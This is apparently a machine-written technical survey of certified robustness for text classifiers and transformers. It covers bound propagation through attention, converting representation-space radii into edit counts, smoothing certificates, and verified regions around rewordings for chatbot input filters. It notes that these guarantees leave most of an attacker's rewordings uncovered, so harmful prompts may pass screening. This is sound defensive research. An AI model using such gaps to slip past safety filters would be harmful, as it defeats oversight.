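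Linear relaxation instead bounds each number in the network from above and below by linear functions of the input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, worked out such bounds for attention, the operation through which a transformer mixes information between positions. Attention multiplies pairs of uncertain numbers. Suppose x lies between lx and ux, and y between ly and uy. Then (x − lx)(y − ly) and (x − lx)(uy − y) cannot be negative, and expanding them gives

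ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly ≤ xy ≤ uy·x + lx·y − lx·uy.

The product now lies between two planes. Substituting such bounds into one another, layer by layer, produces a linear lower bound on the final margin. This bound's minimum over a ball or box is easy to compute. For a list of substitutes, one can find the minimum by adding up the worst candidate's contribution at each position, so the final step doesn't need a box.

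### Why bounds loosen through attention and depth

Interval arithmetic treats every uncertain number as independent of the others. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although x − x is always 0. Attention creates this problem at every layer. It computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, and both depend on the same perturbed words. If a number x between −1 and 1 appears in both vectors, the product x² cannot be negative, but interval arithmetic allows values down to −1.

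Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep these products as polynomials in shared variables. In a small model's first layer, they tested whether the most-attended token stays the same throughout a ball. Averaged over several radii, their method certified a share of cases about 28 percentage points higher than a standard linear-relaxation verifier did.

Bounding each softmax output separately also discards the constraint that attention weights sum to 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues give an example in which three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The intervals alone allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5, but the lower limits already sum to 1, so the only possible values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

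In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) find the exact minimum of any fixed weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score has its own interval. They sort the scores by coefficient, then set those with the smallest coefficients to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits. For K scores, only K + 1 cut-off points need checking. On a two-digit image task with 16 patches per image, this raised the certified share from 20.3% to 77.8% at one noise level. They also prove that no method can do better from the intervals alone, so any further improvement must use relationships between the scores.

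Redrawing a box at every step causes a separate loss of precision, called the wrapping effect. Xie and Alanwar use the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), which rotates a vector by 45 degrees and shortens it by about 15%. A rotated square needs a larger upright square around it, so the interval box grows by 20% per step while the true set shrinks. After 20 steps, the true set has less than 4% of its original width, but the box is 38 times its original width. Linear bounds avoid this loss because they combine the steps before computing upper and lower limits.

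Both effects contribute to the results Shi and colleagues got when they verified transformers of increasing depth. They perturbed one word's vector in restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and computed the largest Euclidean radius each method could certify. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label.

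| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10^−4 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^−7 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10^−10 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer shrinks the radius that interval bounds certify by a factor of several hundred or more. The radius from linear bounds shrinks much less, but at three layers it is still only about 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. Trying every word at a single position already shows whether any substitution there is harmful, so the certified radii are useful for comparing methods but add no further guarantee about single-word substitutions.

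### How far later verifiers reach

Much of the later work has tried to tighten the planes around products. The opposite corners of the rectangle give a second valid pair of planes, and any weighted average of two valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, adjust the weights separately for each proof. On three-layer Yelp models, this increased the average Euclidean radius from 0.130 to 0.142. They left out experiments with more than three perturbed positions because the radii became too small to compare usefully.

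Liu and colleagues use a similar blend and scale to six-layer models, where they certify radii up to 3.6 times those of the earlier linear method. The average time per problem on film-review sentences rose from 11 seconds to 974. They also verify TinyBERT, a compact, pretrained four-layer model. But they perturb a single word within a ball, which they acknowledge may contain few meaningful words, and suggest combining their verifier with boxes drawn around real words.

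Researchers disagree on whether zonotopes are more precise than linear bounds. Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT, their zonotope method, certifies average radii 28 times those of the previous best method, while Huang, Wei and colleagues judge that it is faster than the best linear bounds but no more precise. The two groups may have compared DeepT with different versions of the linear method, since Shi and colleagues describe a slow version and a faster one.

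Another option is to choose an architecture that suits the bounds. Xie and Alanwar trained two-layer recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a stored state. Each step multiplies every coordinate of the state by a nonnegative number and never mixes coordinates, so boxes don't wrap. With up to eight substitutes per word and reviews of up to 512 words, one design reached 83.7% ordinary accuracy and about 75% certified accuracy. For 72.2% of reviews, the certificate also held when any number of copies of a neutral passage preceded the review, even with substitutions allowed in those copies. However, the models had limited memory, and adding 4,096 words of neutral text after a review erased all detectable evidence of the review.

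Tighter relaxations don't always help on models trained for interval bounds. On an earlier set of Xie and Alanwar's models, plain intervals certified between 38.5% and 59% of reviews, while a hybrid of intervals and linear bounds certified between 9% and 48%.

The largest language model in this line of work is GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues certified 41.1% of their test cases on it, taking about 2,700 seconds per input, while random sampling and attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Their results mainly concern which tokens receive the most attention, rather than a final decision about the text. For properties that depend on several layers, they estimate the approximation error by sampling and multiply it by a safety factor, but a strict proof would need a guaranteed limit on the error. The balls they use also extend only 3–7% of the way to the nearest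 token substitution, so they contain no other prompt.

| Work | Largest model | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | small word-level networks | every word, median 10^31 variants per review |
| Xie and Alanwar | two-layer recurrent network, width 64 | every word, up to 8 substitutes each, 512 words |
| Liu and colleagues | six-layer transformer, width 512 | one word's vector, within a ball |
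| Zhang, Huang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | all token vectors, within a ball too small to reach another token |

Some methods cover an enormous number of real texts, but only for small models trained for the purpose. The methods that work on pretrained language models cover balls in representation space that contain little or no text besides the original input.

### When to use this route

This approach is suitable when the texts are short, each position has an explicit list of substitutes, and the classifier is small and can be trained by the developer for the certificate. If the lists allow only a few thousand variants, it is better to run the model on each one, because the answer is exact.

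The construction doesn't cover insertions and deletions. If an attacker adds a word at the start, every later word moves one place and may fall outside the box for its new position. In a model that uses subword tokens, a substitute can have the same effect if it splits into more tokens than the original word. Jia and colleagues avoid the subword problem by using a vocabulary of whole words, and they leave insertions and deletions to future work. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, let the user define string edits such as word duplication in a small programming language, and certify LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, against combinations of these edits. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) extends this kind of proof to transformers, but only those with a single layer.

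Paraphrases are harder still, because nobody can list them word by word. One can draw a box around a sample of paraphrases, but the containment condition then holds only for the sampled sentences. Lipschitz bounds, which limit how far an edit can move a vector, require a count of edits rather than a list of substitutes. Open-ended prompts may have no original text s at all. Someone writing a harmful request from scratch can choose any wording, so a certificate for the variants of one known request leaves most of their options uncovered.

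## Converting a radius in representation space into a number of edits

A guarantee that no two typing errors can change a decision specifies only a maximum number of edits, with no list of substitutes from which to draw boxes. If there is a known limit on how far a small change to the input can move the encoder's output, one can keep the certified ball around E(s) and calculate how many edits to s are certain to leave its representation inside the ball.

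### The rule for continuous inputs

An encoder has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

Suppose the head makes the same decision at every vector whose distance from E(x) is less than R. If the distance between x and x′ is less than R/L, the distance between E(x) and E(x′) is less than L × R/L = R, so the head makes the same decision for both. A radius of R in representation space therefore guarantees a radius of R/L at the input.

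Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, use this rule to make randomized smoothing cheaper for image classifiers. Ordinary smoothing sends many noisy copies of an image, often 100,000, through the entire network. Zeng and colleagues run the encoder once on the clean image, add the noise to its output, and send the noisy copies through the remaining layers only. The smoothing theorem gives a radius at the hidden layer, and dividing by L converts it into a radius for the image. (Their Theorem 1, as printed, assigns L to the layers after the split, but the proof uses the encoder's constant, which is the one the rule needs.)

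Tight upper bounds on L are hard to compute for an ordinary network, so Zeng and colleagues build the encoder from layers that never increase distances. Orthogonal convolutions preserve the distance between any two inputs. GroupSort, which sorts the numbers within small groups, replaces ReLU. Sorting can bring two vectors closer together, since (1, 2) and (2, 1) both become (1, 2), but it never moves them farther apart. L is therefore at most 1, and the hidden-layer radius applies to the image unchanged.

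On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they compared ordinary smoothing with a version in which half of the network's blocks were orthogonal:

| Noise σ | Seconds per image | Accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.2 → 7.9 | 80.8% → 77.6% | 0.472 → 0.444 |
| 0.50 | 12.7 → 7.8 | 68.2% → 66.7% | 0.564 → 0.533 |
| 1.00 | 13.0 → 8.0 | 49.4% → 50.7% | 0.532 → 0.524 |

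Certification took 30% to 39% less time. The average certified radius fell by 5.93%, 5.50% and 1.50% in relative terms, which the paper describes as a loss in performance. Accuracy fell by 3.2 and 1.6 percentage points at the two lower noise levels and rose by 1.4 points at the highest. Without noise, the orthogonal layers lowered accuracy more, from 93.2% to 86.9%. Making 13 of the 18 blocks orthogonal cut the certification time to about 6 seconds, but accuracy without noise fell to 79.4%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, certification took about half as long and the average radius shrank by 9% to 19%.

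Zeng and colleagues also point out that rescaling an encoder cannot improve the result, because doubling all its outputs doubles both the radius R and the encoder's constant L. A radius at a hidden layer therefore measures robustness only after it is divided by L.

### From distances to edits

Text has no continuous distance between inputs of the kind that images have. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) treats edit distance as the appropriate measure for language models. The rule then needs the largest displacement that one edit can cause:

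D = max ‖E(t) − E(t′)‖ over all pairs of texts t, t′ that are one edit apart.

If s′ is k edits away from s, a chain of k + 1 texts connects them, each one edit from the next. Each step moves the representation by at most D, so E(s′) is within kD of E(s) by the triangle inequality. The certificate covers every text within k edits if kD is less than R.

For k = 1, D only has to cover edits to s itself. For larger k, it must also cover edits to the intermediate texts, so in practice D has to hold for every text the model accepts. Before trying to prove anything about D, a quick test is to measure how far a sample of edits moves the representation. If any one edit moves it by R or more, the rule certifies zero edits. A sample cannot establish that D holds for all edits.

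In the toy example, let B and C be the only texts one edit away from A. C is farther from A than B is, so D is 0.721, while the certified radius R is 0.354. R/D is 0.49, so the rule certifies zero edits, although both edits are harmless.

The rule uses the shortest distance to the boundary and the longest move in any direction, although no edit moves the representation that far toward the boundary. The edit from A to C moves the representation by 0.721 but brings it only 0.141 closer to the boundary, well below the 0.354 needed to reach it.

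Bounding the change in the score rather than the change in position avoids this loss. The sum z1 + z2 changes by 0.4 from A to B and by 0.2 from A to C, and A is 0.5 above the threshold, so one edit is safe. However, finding these changes requires running the model on B and C, which already gives their labels. Without those runs, we would multiply the limits for the two parts of the model. The head can change the score by at most √2 per unit of distance, so one edit can change it by at most √2 × 0.721 = 1.02. Dividing the margin of 0.5 by 1.02 gives 0.49 again.

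Whether R or D is harder to get depends on where one splits the model. Directly after the embedding table, D for substitutions is the largest distance between any two vectors in the table. Finding it for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens means comparing about 8 billion pairs, which is feasible, but verifiers can prove only small radii there. Near the end of the network, R is easy to compute but D is not.

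### Classifiers built for edit distance

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, use a method called LipsLev to compute such a limit for small convolutional classifiers that read text one character at a time. Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, here counts inserted, deleted and substituted characters.

An insertion shifts all later characters, so a position-by-position comparison would find a difference at almost every position from there on. LipsLev instead uses the ERP distance, which is the smallest total over all alignments of the two sequences. Each matched pair of vectors adds the distance between them to the total, and each unmatched vector adds its length. The distance between "cat" and "at" is therefore only the length of the vector for "c".

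The method then limits how much each layer can enlarge this distance:

- In the embedding table, one edit costs at most M(E), the larger of two numbers: the length of the longest character vector and the greatest distance between two character vectors.
- A convolution with a window of q characters uses each input vector in q outputs, multiplying it by a different matrix each time. The total change grows by at most the sum of the norms of these matrices, M(K).
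- ReLU never increases the distance, and neither does adding up the vectors from all positions.
- The last layer multiplies the summed vector by a weight vector for each class. The lead of class y over class y′ changes by at most ‖w_y − w_y′‖ times the change in that vector.

For a network with one convolution, a single edit can therefore change the lead of y over y′ by at most

G = ‖w_y − w_y′‖ · M(K) · M(E).

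Dividing the lead by G and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot make y′ overtake y. The certified radius is the smallest such number over all rival classes. The calculation requires running the model once. It can be adapted to a particular text, because M(E) only needs to cover replacements for characters that the text contains.

Ordinary training makes G far too large. On SST-2, a collection of short film-review excerpts, models trained this way were 86% to 89% accurate, but G was between 129 and 2,850, and no text could be certified for even one edit. Penalizing G during training did not solve the problem. With the strongest penalty, one model reached 56.2% accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy, about what a classifier gets by giving every text the same label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues had more success by dividing each layer's output by its own constant, which keeps G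 at or below 1 throughout training.

The tests of these models used 1,000 texts from each of three collections and 50 from Fake-News. LipsLev works with several norms, and the table shows results for the norm that certified the most texts at one edit.

| Collection | Original texts | One edit, every variant checked | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
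| AG-News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

At one edit, the exact accuracy is known, and LipsLev fails to certify more than half of the robust texts in SST-2 and IMDB. A result of zero certified edits is therefore weak evidence that a text is vulnerable. At two edits, the true accuracy lies between the last two columns, which are far apart on every dataset except Fake-News.

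Longer texts were easier to certify. The AG-News texts that LipsLev certified for one edit averaged 259 characters, and the others averaged 228. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character matters less to the meaning of a long text. The architecture probably helps too. It sums over positions to compute the score, so a long text can build up a large lead for the predicted class, while the limit on how much one edit can change the score stays the same. This may also explain the results on Fake-News, whose articles are much longer than the other texts.

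LipsLev's main advantage is speed. It took less than 0.02 seconds per text, while checking every variant at one edit took between 2 seconds and 20 minutes, depending on the collection. A text has up to 33,742 such variants in SST-2 and up to 85,686 in AG-News. Checking every variant at two edits was impractical.

Extending the method to current language models would require solving two further problems. First, the tokenizer can turn a single changed character into several changed tokens, and nobody has a general limit on how many. Second, standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over continuous inputs, so multiplying the constants of the layers no longer bounds D. D is still finite for any particular transformer, because there are only finitely many prompts up to its length limit.

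### Radii for permutations and embedding shifts

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, use randomized smoothing, so they need no Lipschitz constant for the classifier. They represent a text as a table with a fixed number of rows, n, one for each word's embedding, and fill unused rows with padding. An edit becomes a change to the embeddings, a change in their order, or both. To insert a word, for example, one overwrites the last row with the new word's embedding and then moves that row to the right place. Each type of edit has its own smoothing noise and its own radius:

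| Edit | Noise | What the radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | random synonyms, with closer ones more likely | sum of the substitutes' similarity ranks |
| Reordering | random shuffling | sum of the distances that words move |
| Insertion | shuffling, plus Gaussian noise on the embeddings | movement, plus Euclidean change in the embeddings |
| Deletion | shuffling, plus random removal of words | movement, plus number of words removed |

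The synonym radius is easy to translate into text. Replacing a word with its closest synonym uses 1 unit of the radius, replacing it with its second-closest uses 2, and so on. With a radius of 200, an attacker may replace every word in a 50-word sentence with any of that word's four closest synonyms.

With the BERT language model on IMDB reviews and the lowest noise level, the reported certified accuracy was 89.6% for substitution, 92.2% for reordering, 90.8% for insertion and 91.4% for deletion, close to the 91.5% ordinary accuracy of a normally trained model. Certified accuracy falls as the required radius increases, so these percentages alone do not show how many edits an attacker may make.

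*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a competing method that smooths over tokens, works out how many insertions and deletions the Text-CRS radius covers. If someone inserts one word at the start of a text that fills all 43 rows, the new word moves 42 places, from the last row to the first, and each of the other 42 words moves one place, for a total of 84. In general, covering any r insertions or deletions in an input of n words requires a movement radius of at least 2r(n − r), as long as r is at most half of n. Text-CRS computes its certified radius as a multiple of the classifier's lead in probability, and that radius cannot exceed n even when the classifier is completely confident. Covering even one edit requires a radius of at least 2(n − 1), which is larger than n for any input of more than two words, so the certificate covers no arbitrary insertions or deletions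 in such inputs.

The embedding radius is also too small to cover the insertion of one arbitrary word. In the worst case, r new words change the table by √r · D*, where D* is the largest distance between any two word embeddings, and the radii that Zhang, Hong and colleagues report are smaller than D*.

The movement formula may understate what the smoothed classifier can withstand. For insertions and deletions, Text-CRS shuffles the whole text uniformly at random. Shuffling a reordered text gives the same distribution as shuffling the original, so no reordering can change the smoothed decision. The movement condition is then unnecessary, and for deletions the remaining condition is already a number of words. This argument doesn't help with insertions, because the embedding radius is still below D*. The shuffling also prevents the smoothed classifier from using word order.

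### How close tokens are to each other

The distance between two words varies greatly from pair to pair, and the most distant pair determines D*. *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats a substitution as a small continuous change, because synonyms have similar embeddings. A radius too small for arbitrary words could still cover synonyms.

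Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, make this comparison for a modern model. They mainly study what happens when Gaussian noise changes a model's weights. Performance hardly changes up to some noise level and then collapses, and they call the stable region a basin. The embedding table is part of the weights, so replacing a token in the prompt has roughly the same effect as changing that token's row in the table. Suppose an attacker replaces k tokens, and the i-th replacement is at distance di from the original. If p is the average score of the noisy model on the original input, its score on the new input is at least about

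Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(d1² + … + dk²)/σ).

Qwen2.5-7B's average safety score on a set of harmful requests was shown to be at least 0.9 with noise of σ = 0.003. For a single prompt with a score of 0.9, the formula guarantees that the score stays above 0.5 as long as the combined distance is below 0.003 × Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 0.0038. The model's embeddings have 3,584 coordinates, so if only one token changes, its coordinates can change by an average of about 0.00006 each.

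Chen and colleagues find that some pairs of tokens are so close that substituting one for the other makes little difference. Their examples are the same word with and without a leading space, and certain special tokens and punctuation marks. Only a small fraction of substitutions have so little effect, they find. So the radius covers some real edits, but few that an attacker would want to make.

The paper describes the analysis as heuristic. Changing a row of the embedding table changes the corresponding token everywhere it appears in the prompt, but an attacker can replace one occurrence and leave the others. The radius also doesn't cover attacks that change how the text splits into tokens, such as random capitalization.

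The square root in the formula improves on the general rule. Substitutions at different positions change different coordinates of the input, so k changes of size D add up to √k · D, not kD. A radius of 3D at the embedding layer then covers eight substitutions instead of two. But both versions can certify an edit only if R is larger than D, and for arbitrary tokens it usually isn't.

### The constants of useful transformers

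If a transformer had a small Lipschitz constant, one could certify a radius near its output and convert it into a radius at the embeddings, as Zeng and colleagues did for images. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested how small the constant can be while the model remains useful. They removed layer normalization, rescaled attention so that its Lipschitz constant is finite on bounded inputs, and replaced each skip connection with a weighted average. After every training step, they limited the norms of the weight matrices. Multiplying and adding the Lipschitz bounds for the individual parts gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole model.

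They trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often each one predicted the next token correctly:

| Model | Upper bound on L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without constraints | none | 39.4% |
| Tightest constraint | 10 | 21.2% |
| Intermediate constraint | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| Loosest constraint | 10^264 | 39.5% |

With a bound of 10^264, a radius of 1 at the output becomes 10^−264 at the embeddings. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10^−45, so the converted ball contains no embedding other than the original.

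The true constant may be much smaller than the bound, which grows quickly with depth because the limits for successive layers multiply. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10^264 bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. But computing the exact constant is computationally hard, and a guarantee can only use a proven bound.

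Training methods also affect the constant. In a separate experiment, Newhouse and colleagues trained a small image classifier with a bound of 15.2 that reached 45% accuracy, the same as a conventionally trained network with a bound of 7,619. A small three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Large constants are therefore not always necessary, but nobody has shown that a language model can be competitive without one.

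Even a small constant of this kind would not convert a radius into a number of edits. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by the largest change at any one position, using the root mean square of the coordinates. They cap each embedding at size 1, so replacing any number of tokens moves the input by at most 2. A converted radius above 2 would therefore mean that every text of the same length gets the same decision. A smaller radius would guarantee the same decision when any number of tokens are replaced, provided each replacement is similar enough to the original token.

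### When the conversion gives a useful number

The ratio R/D determines whether the conversion is worth attempting, because the number of certified edits is R/D rounded down. A ratio below 1 certifies no edits, whether it is 0.9 or 10^−264. A ratio of at least 1 but below 2 certifies one edit, but for short texts one can often check every possible single edit instead, unless a system needs the answer in milliseconds. At 2 or above, the conversion can provide a guarantee that exhaustive checking usually cannot.

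So far, R/D ratios above 2 are common only for small classifiers trained for this purpose and used for easy tasks on long texts. For a pretrained transformer, R is small at the embedding layer, and no useful upper bound on D is known at later layers.

If the ratio is too low, restricting the permitted edits may help more than tightening the proof. D falls if an attacker may use only synonyms or neighbouring keys, although the guarantee then covers only those edits. One can also bound each edit separately instead of using the maximum for all of them. At the embedding layer, where the distance between any two tokens is known, the certificate covers every combination of substitutions whose squared distances add up to less than R². A defender can check this condition for any proposed set of substitutions, and it can be useful even when the guaranteed number of arbitrary edits is zero.

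## Building regions from example sentences and measuring what they cover

"Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" are requests for the same information but share almost no words. Swapping synonyms cannot turn one into the other, and an edit limit large enough to cover both would also cover many unrelated questions. Programs and language models can easily produce rewordings, so one can embed a sample of them, draw a region around the resulting vectors, and try to prove that the head makes the same decision throughout it. The region may also cover rewordings that were not in the sample.

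Casadio and colleagues developed this approach for small classifiers that screen questions before a chatbot answers them. One classifier recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, because new laws forbid chatbots from misleading people about this. Another recognises medical questions so that the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. A pretrained sentence encoder supplies the vectors. In the main experiments, the head is a two-layer network that receives 30 coordinates per sentence. The proofs concern only this head.

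Because of the embedding gap, nobody can list a region's sentences by running the encoder backwards, and some of those sentences may have the wrong meaning. When asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", the chatbot Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a region contains the vectors of both sentences and the proof succeeds, the head is certain to misclassify the second sentence.

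### From one sentence to a region

The procedure starts by generating variants of a sentence. Character-level edits insert, delete, repeat or swap characters, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. Word-level edits delete or repeat a word, add a negation, or change the word order, the tense or the number of a verb. Casadio and colleagues generated whole-sentence rewordings with Polyjuice, a GPT-2 model trained to write variations of a sentence, and later with Vicuna. Six word-level edits of "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" produce variants such as "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?". The encoder then turns the original and its six variants into seven vectors.

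The region is a box, or hyper-rectangle, around these vectors. An upright box would contain a lot of empty space when the points lie along a diagonal, so the method rotates the axes before drawing it. Singular value decomposition factors the matrix X, whose rows are the vectors, as X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the vectors extend most. The rows of XV are the same points measured along these directions, and the box encloses them. Applying the same rotation to the weights of the head's first layer leaves the head's decisions unchanged.

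In the toy example, the proof failed for the upright box around A, B and C, which has an area of 0.72. Singular value decomposition turns the axes by about 45 degrees. The rotated box measures 0.42 by 1.28, an area of about 0.53. Its lowest score is 3.8, at C, so the proof succeeds.

The rotation should be fitted to more than one sentence's variants. Seven vectors span at most seven directions, so a box aligned with them alone would have no width in the other 23, and almost no new sentence could fall inside it. Casadio and colleagues report boxes with nonzero volume, which suggests that they fitted the rotation to a larger set.

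A large box may also enclose sentences of the other class. To exclude one, a shrinking algorithm finds the nearer face of the box in each dimension and counts how many sentences of the right class the box would lose if that face moved just past the unwanted sentence. It then moves the face that loses the fewest. Variants of the unwanted sentence may remain inside, and if the head classifies them correctly, no proof over the box can succeed. The sentences can also be split into clusters with a smaller box around each, but these boxes may still enclose some unwanted sentences.

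Training then adapts the head to the boxes. At each step, an attack called projected gradient descent searches the box for a badly classified vector. It repeatedly moves a vector in the direction that increases the loss and returns it to the box whenever it leaves. Casadio and colleagues scale the move in each dimension to the box's width in that dimension. The head learns to classify these vectors correctly. After training, a verifier attempts the proof for each box.

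### Three measures

For regions S1, …, Sl that should all belong to one class, Casadio and colleagues define:

- **Verifiability** = (1/l) Σ v(Si), where v(Si) is 1 if the verifier proves that the head outputs the right class throughout Si, and 0 otherwise.
- **Generalisability** = |V ∩ (S1 ∪ … ∪ Sl)| / |V|, where V contains the vectors of newly generated sentences that should belong to the class.
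- **Embedding error** = (1/l) Σ 1[W ∩ Si ≠ ∅], where W contains the vectors of sentences from the other class. The bracket is 1 if at least one of them lies in Si, and 0 otherwise.

Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one wrong-class sentence, so a region with fifty such sentences counts the same as a region with one. The share of wrong-class sentences that fall into any region is a separate measure, which the paper calls false positives.

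The paper first measured cubes, in which each coordinate may differ from the original sentence's by up to ε, and then boxes around rewordings. It also tested a single box around all sentences of the class, shrunk to exclude the other class. It used ERAN, an incomplete verifier.

| Questions | Region | Verifiability | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
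| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| Robot | one shrunken box | 0.00% | 50.91% |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical | one shrunken box | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The small medical cubes contain 10 of 11,209 new variants, so they cover almost nothing beyond the original sentences. Someone who saw only the 97.86% would still choose them. Dividing the class into 50 to 250 clusters did not solve the problem, because ERAN proved at most 4.08% of the resulting boxes.

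### Boxes around rewordings

Boxes drawn around the variants of each sentence did better than cubes of similar size. The verifiability figures below come from Marabou, a complete verifier. The trained heads were trained on the boxes listed for the same questions.

| Questions | Region | Average volume | Verifiability, ordinary head | Verifiability, trained head | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
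| Robot | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 1.0 × 10^−30 | 1.79% | 12.17% | 38.47% |
| Robot | word-level boxes | 1.3 × 10^−30 | 11.69% | 45.12% | 47.67% |
| Medical | cubes, ε = 0.05 | 1.0 × 10^−30 | 37.96% | 57.45% | 28.49% |
| Medical | Polyjuice boxes | 2.0 × 10^−28 | 61.57% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

For the robot questions, the boxes and cubes have nearly the same volume, so the improvement comes mostly from the shape. The medical boxes have 200 times the volume of the cubes, which in 30 dimensions makes them about 19% wider on average. They contain hardly any more of the new variants than the cubes do, but the verifier proves many more of the boxes.

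The generalisability figures include boxes for which the proof failed. Even with the trained head, Marabou verified fewer than half of the boxes used for the 47.67% figure, so that figure is not the share of robot variants with a guarantee.

Training on the boxes lowered accuracy on test questions by about one percentage point. Adding the variants to the training data as ordinary examples instead did not improve verifiability, which stayed at 11.30% for the word-level boxes and fell to 38.22% for the Polyjuice boxes. Results also depend on the verifier. With the same trained head and Polyjuice boxes, ERAN proved 57.36% and α,β-CROWN, another verifier, proved 88.41%. A low percentage may therefore reflect a weak verifier rather than a fragile classifier.

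Casadio and colleagues also compared the boxes with the smallest box around the whole training set. The word-level boxes together fill about 6 × 10^−23 of its volume and the Polyjuice boxes about 10^−20. (The paper labels these figures as percentages, but the volumes it lists show that they are plain fractions.) The boxes still contain 47.67% and 28.74% of the new variants, respectively, which is encouraging, but they are less narrow than their volumes suggest. An average word-level box is about 14% as wide as the training set in each of the 30 dimensions, and 0.14^30 is about 2 × 10^−26.

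### Sentences of the wrong class

In a later experiment, the boxes enclosed a mixture of character edits, word edits and Vicuna rewordings. Here generalisability counts only variants inside boxes that Marabou verified. The filtered boxes leave out any variant whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less with the original's. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way.

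| Questions | Head and boxes | Verifiability | Generalisability | Boxes with a wrong-class sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | ordinary head | 2.56% | 2.85% | 1 of 3,400 |
| Robot | trained on the boxes | 15.92% | 19.00% | 1 of 3,400 |
| Robot | trained on filtered boxes | 21.89% | 21.65% | 3 of 3,400 |
| Medical | ordinary head | 58.71% | 58.82% | 0 of 989 |
| Medical | trained on the boxes | 70.61% | 70.05% | 0 of 989 |
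| Medical | trained on filtered boxes | 73.47% | 70.60% | 0 of 989 |

Filtering raised the embedding error for robot questions from 0.03% to 0.09%, even though it made the boxes smaller. The measure counts errors only in proved boxes but divides by all 3,400 boxes, so the error probably rose because the verifier proved more boxes, about 744 instead of 541. Among the proved boxes alone, the error rate after filtering is about 0.4%.

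Some of these errors are debatable. One box contained a variant of "Are you a chump?", which resembles "Are you a robot?" in form but is not about the chatbot's identity. The dataset also lists the scrambled question "are robot you you a" as a negative example, although reordering the words of a positive example could produce nearly the same string.

The harm from an embedding error depends on which class the proof concerns. If the class is "questions about being a robot", an error makes the chatbot give an unnecessary disclosure. If it is "safe prompts", a dangerous prompt inside the region is certain to get through.

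The variants are another source of error. Two people checked 290 of them against the originals. For Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions, one judged that the label was still correct in 78% of cases and the other in 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones were wrong. Cosine similarity can't determine which labels are still correct, because it relies on the same kind of encoder whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. The share of variants that passed the filter differed by up to 15 percentage points between encoders.

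The trained heads had lower verifiability with a GPT-based encoder of 2.7 billion parameters than with the 22-million-parameter encoder in the table. Verifiability fell from 21.89% to 11.63% on robot questions and from 73.47% to 24.92% on medical ones. The larger encoder spread the variants out more, so the boxes had far greater volume.

### Sampling in place of an inverse map

An exact inverse map would return every sentence in a region. Generalisability is a test that needs only the encoder. Each generated sentence is encoded, and it counts as inside the box if every coordinate lies within the box's limits. If the generator draws sentences at random, the share that falls inside estimates the probability that its next sentence will too. With 11,209 independent sentences, the standard error would be below half a percentage point. The true uncertainty is larger because variants of the same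 question tend to fall inside or outside together.

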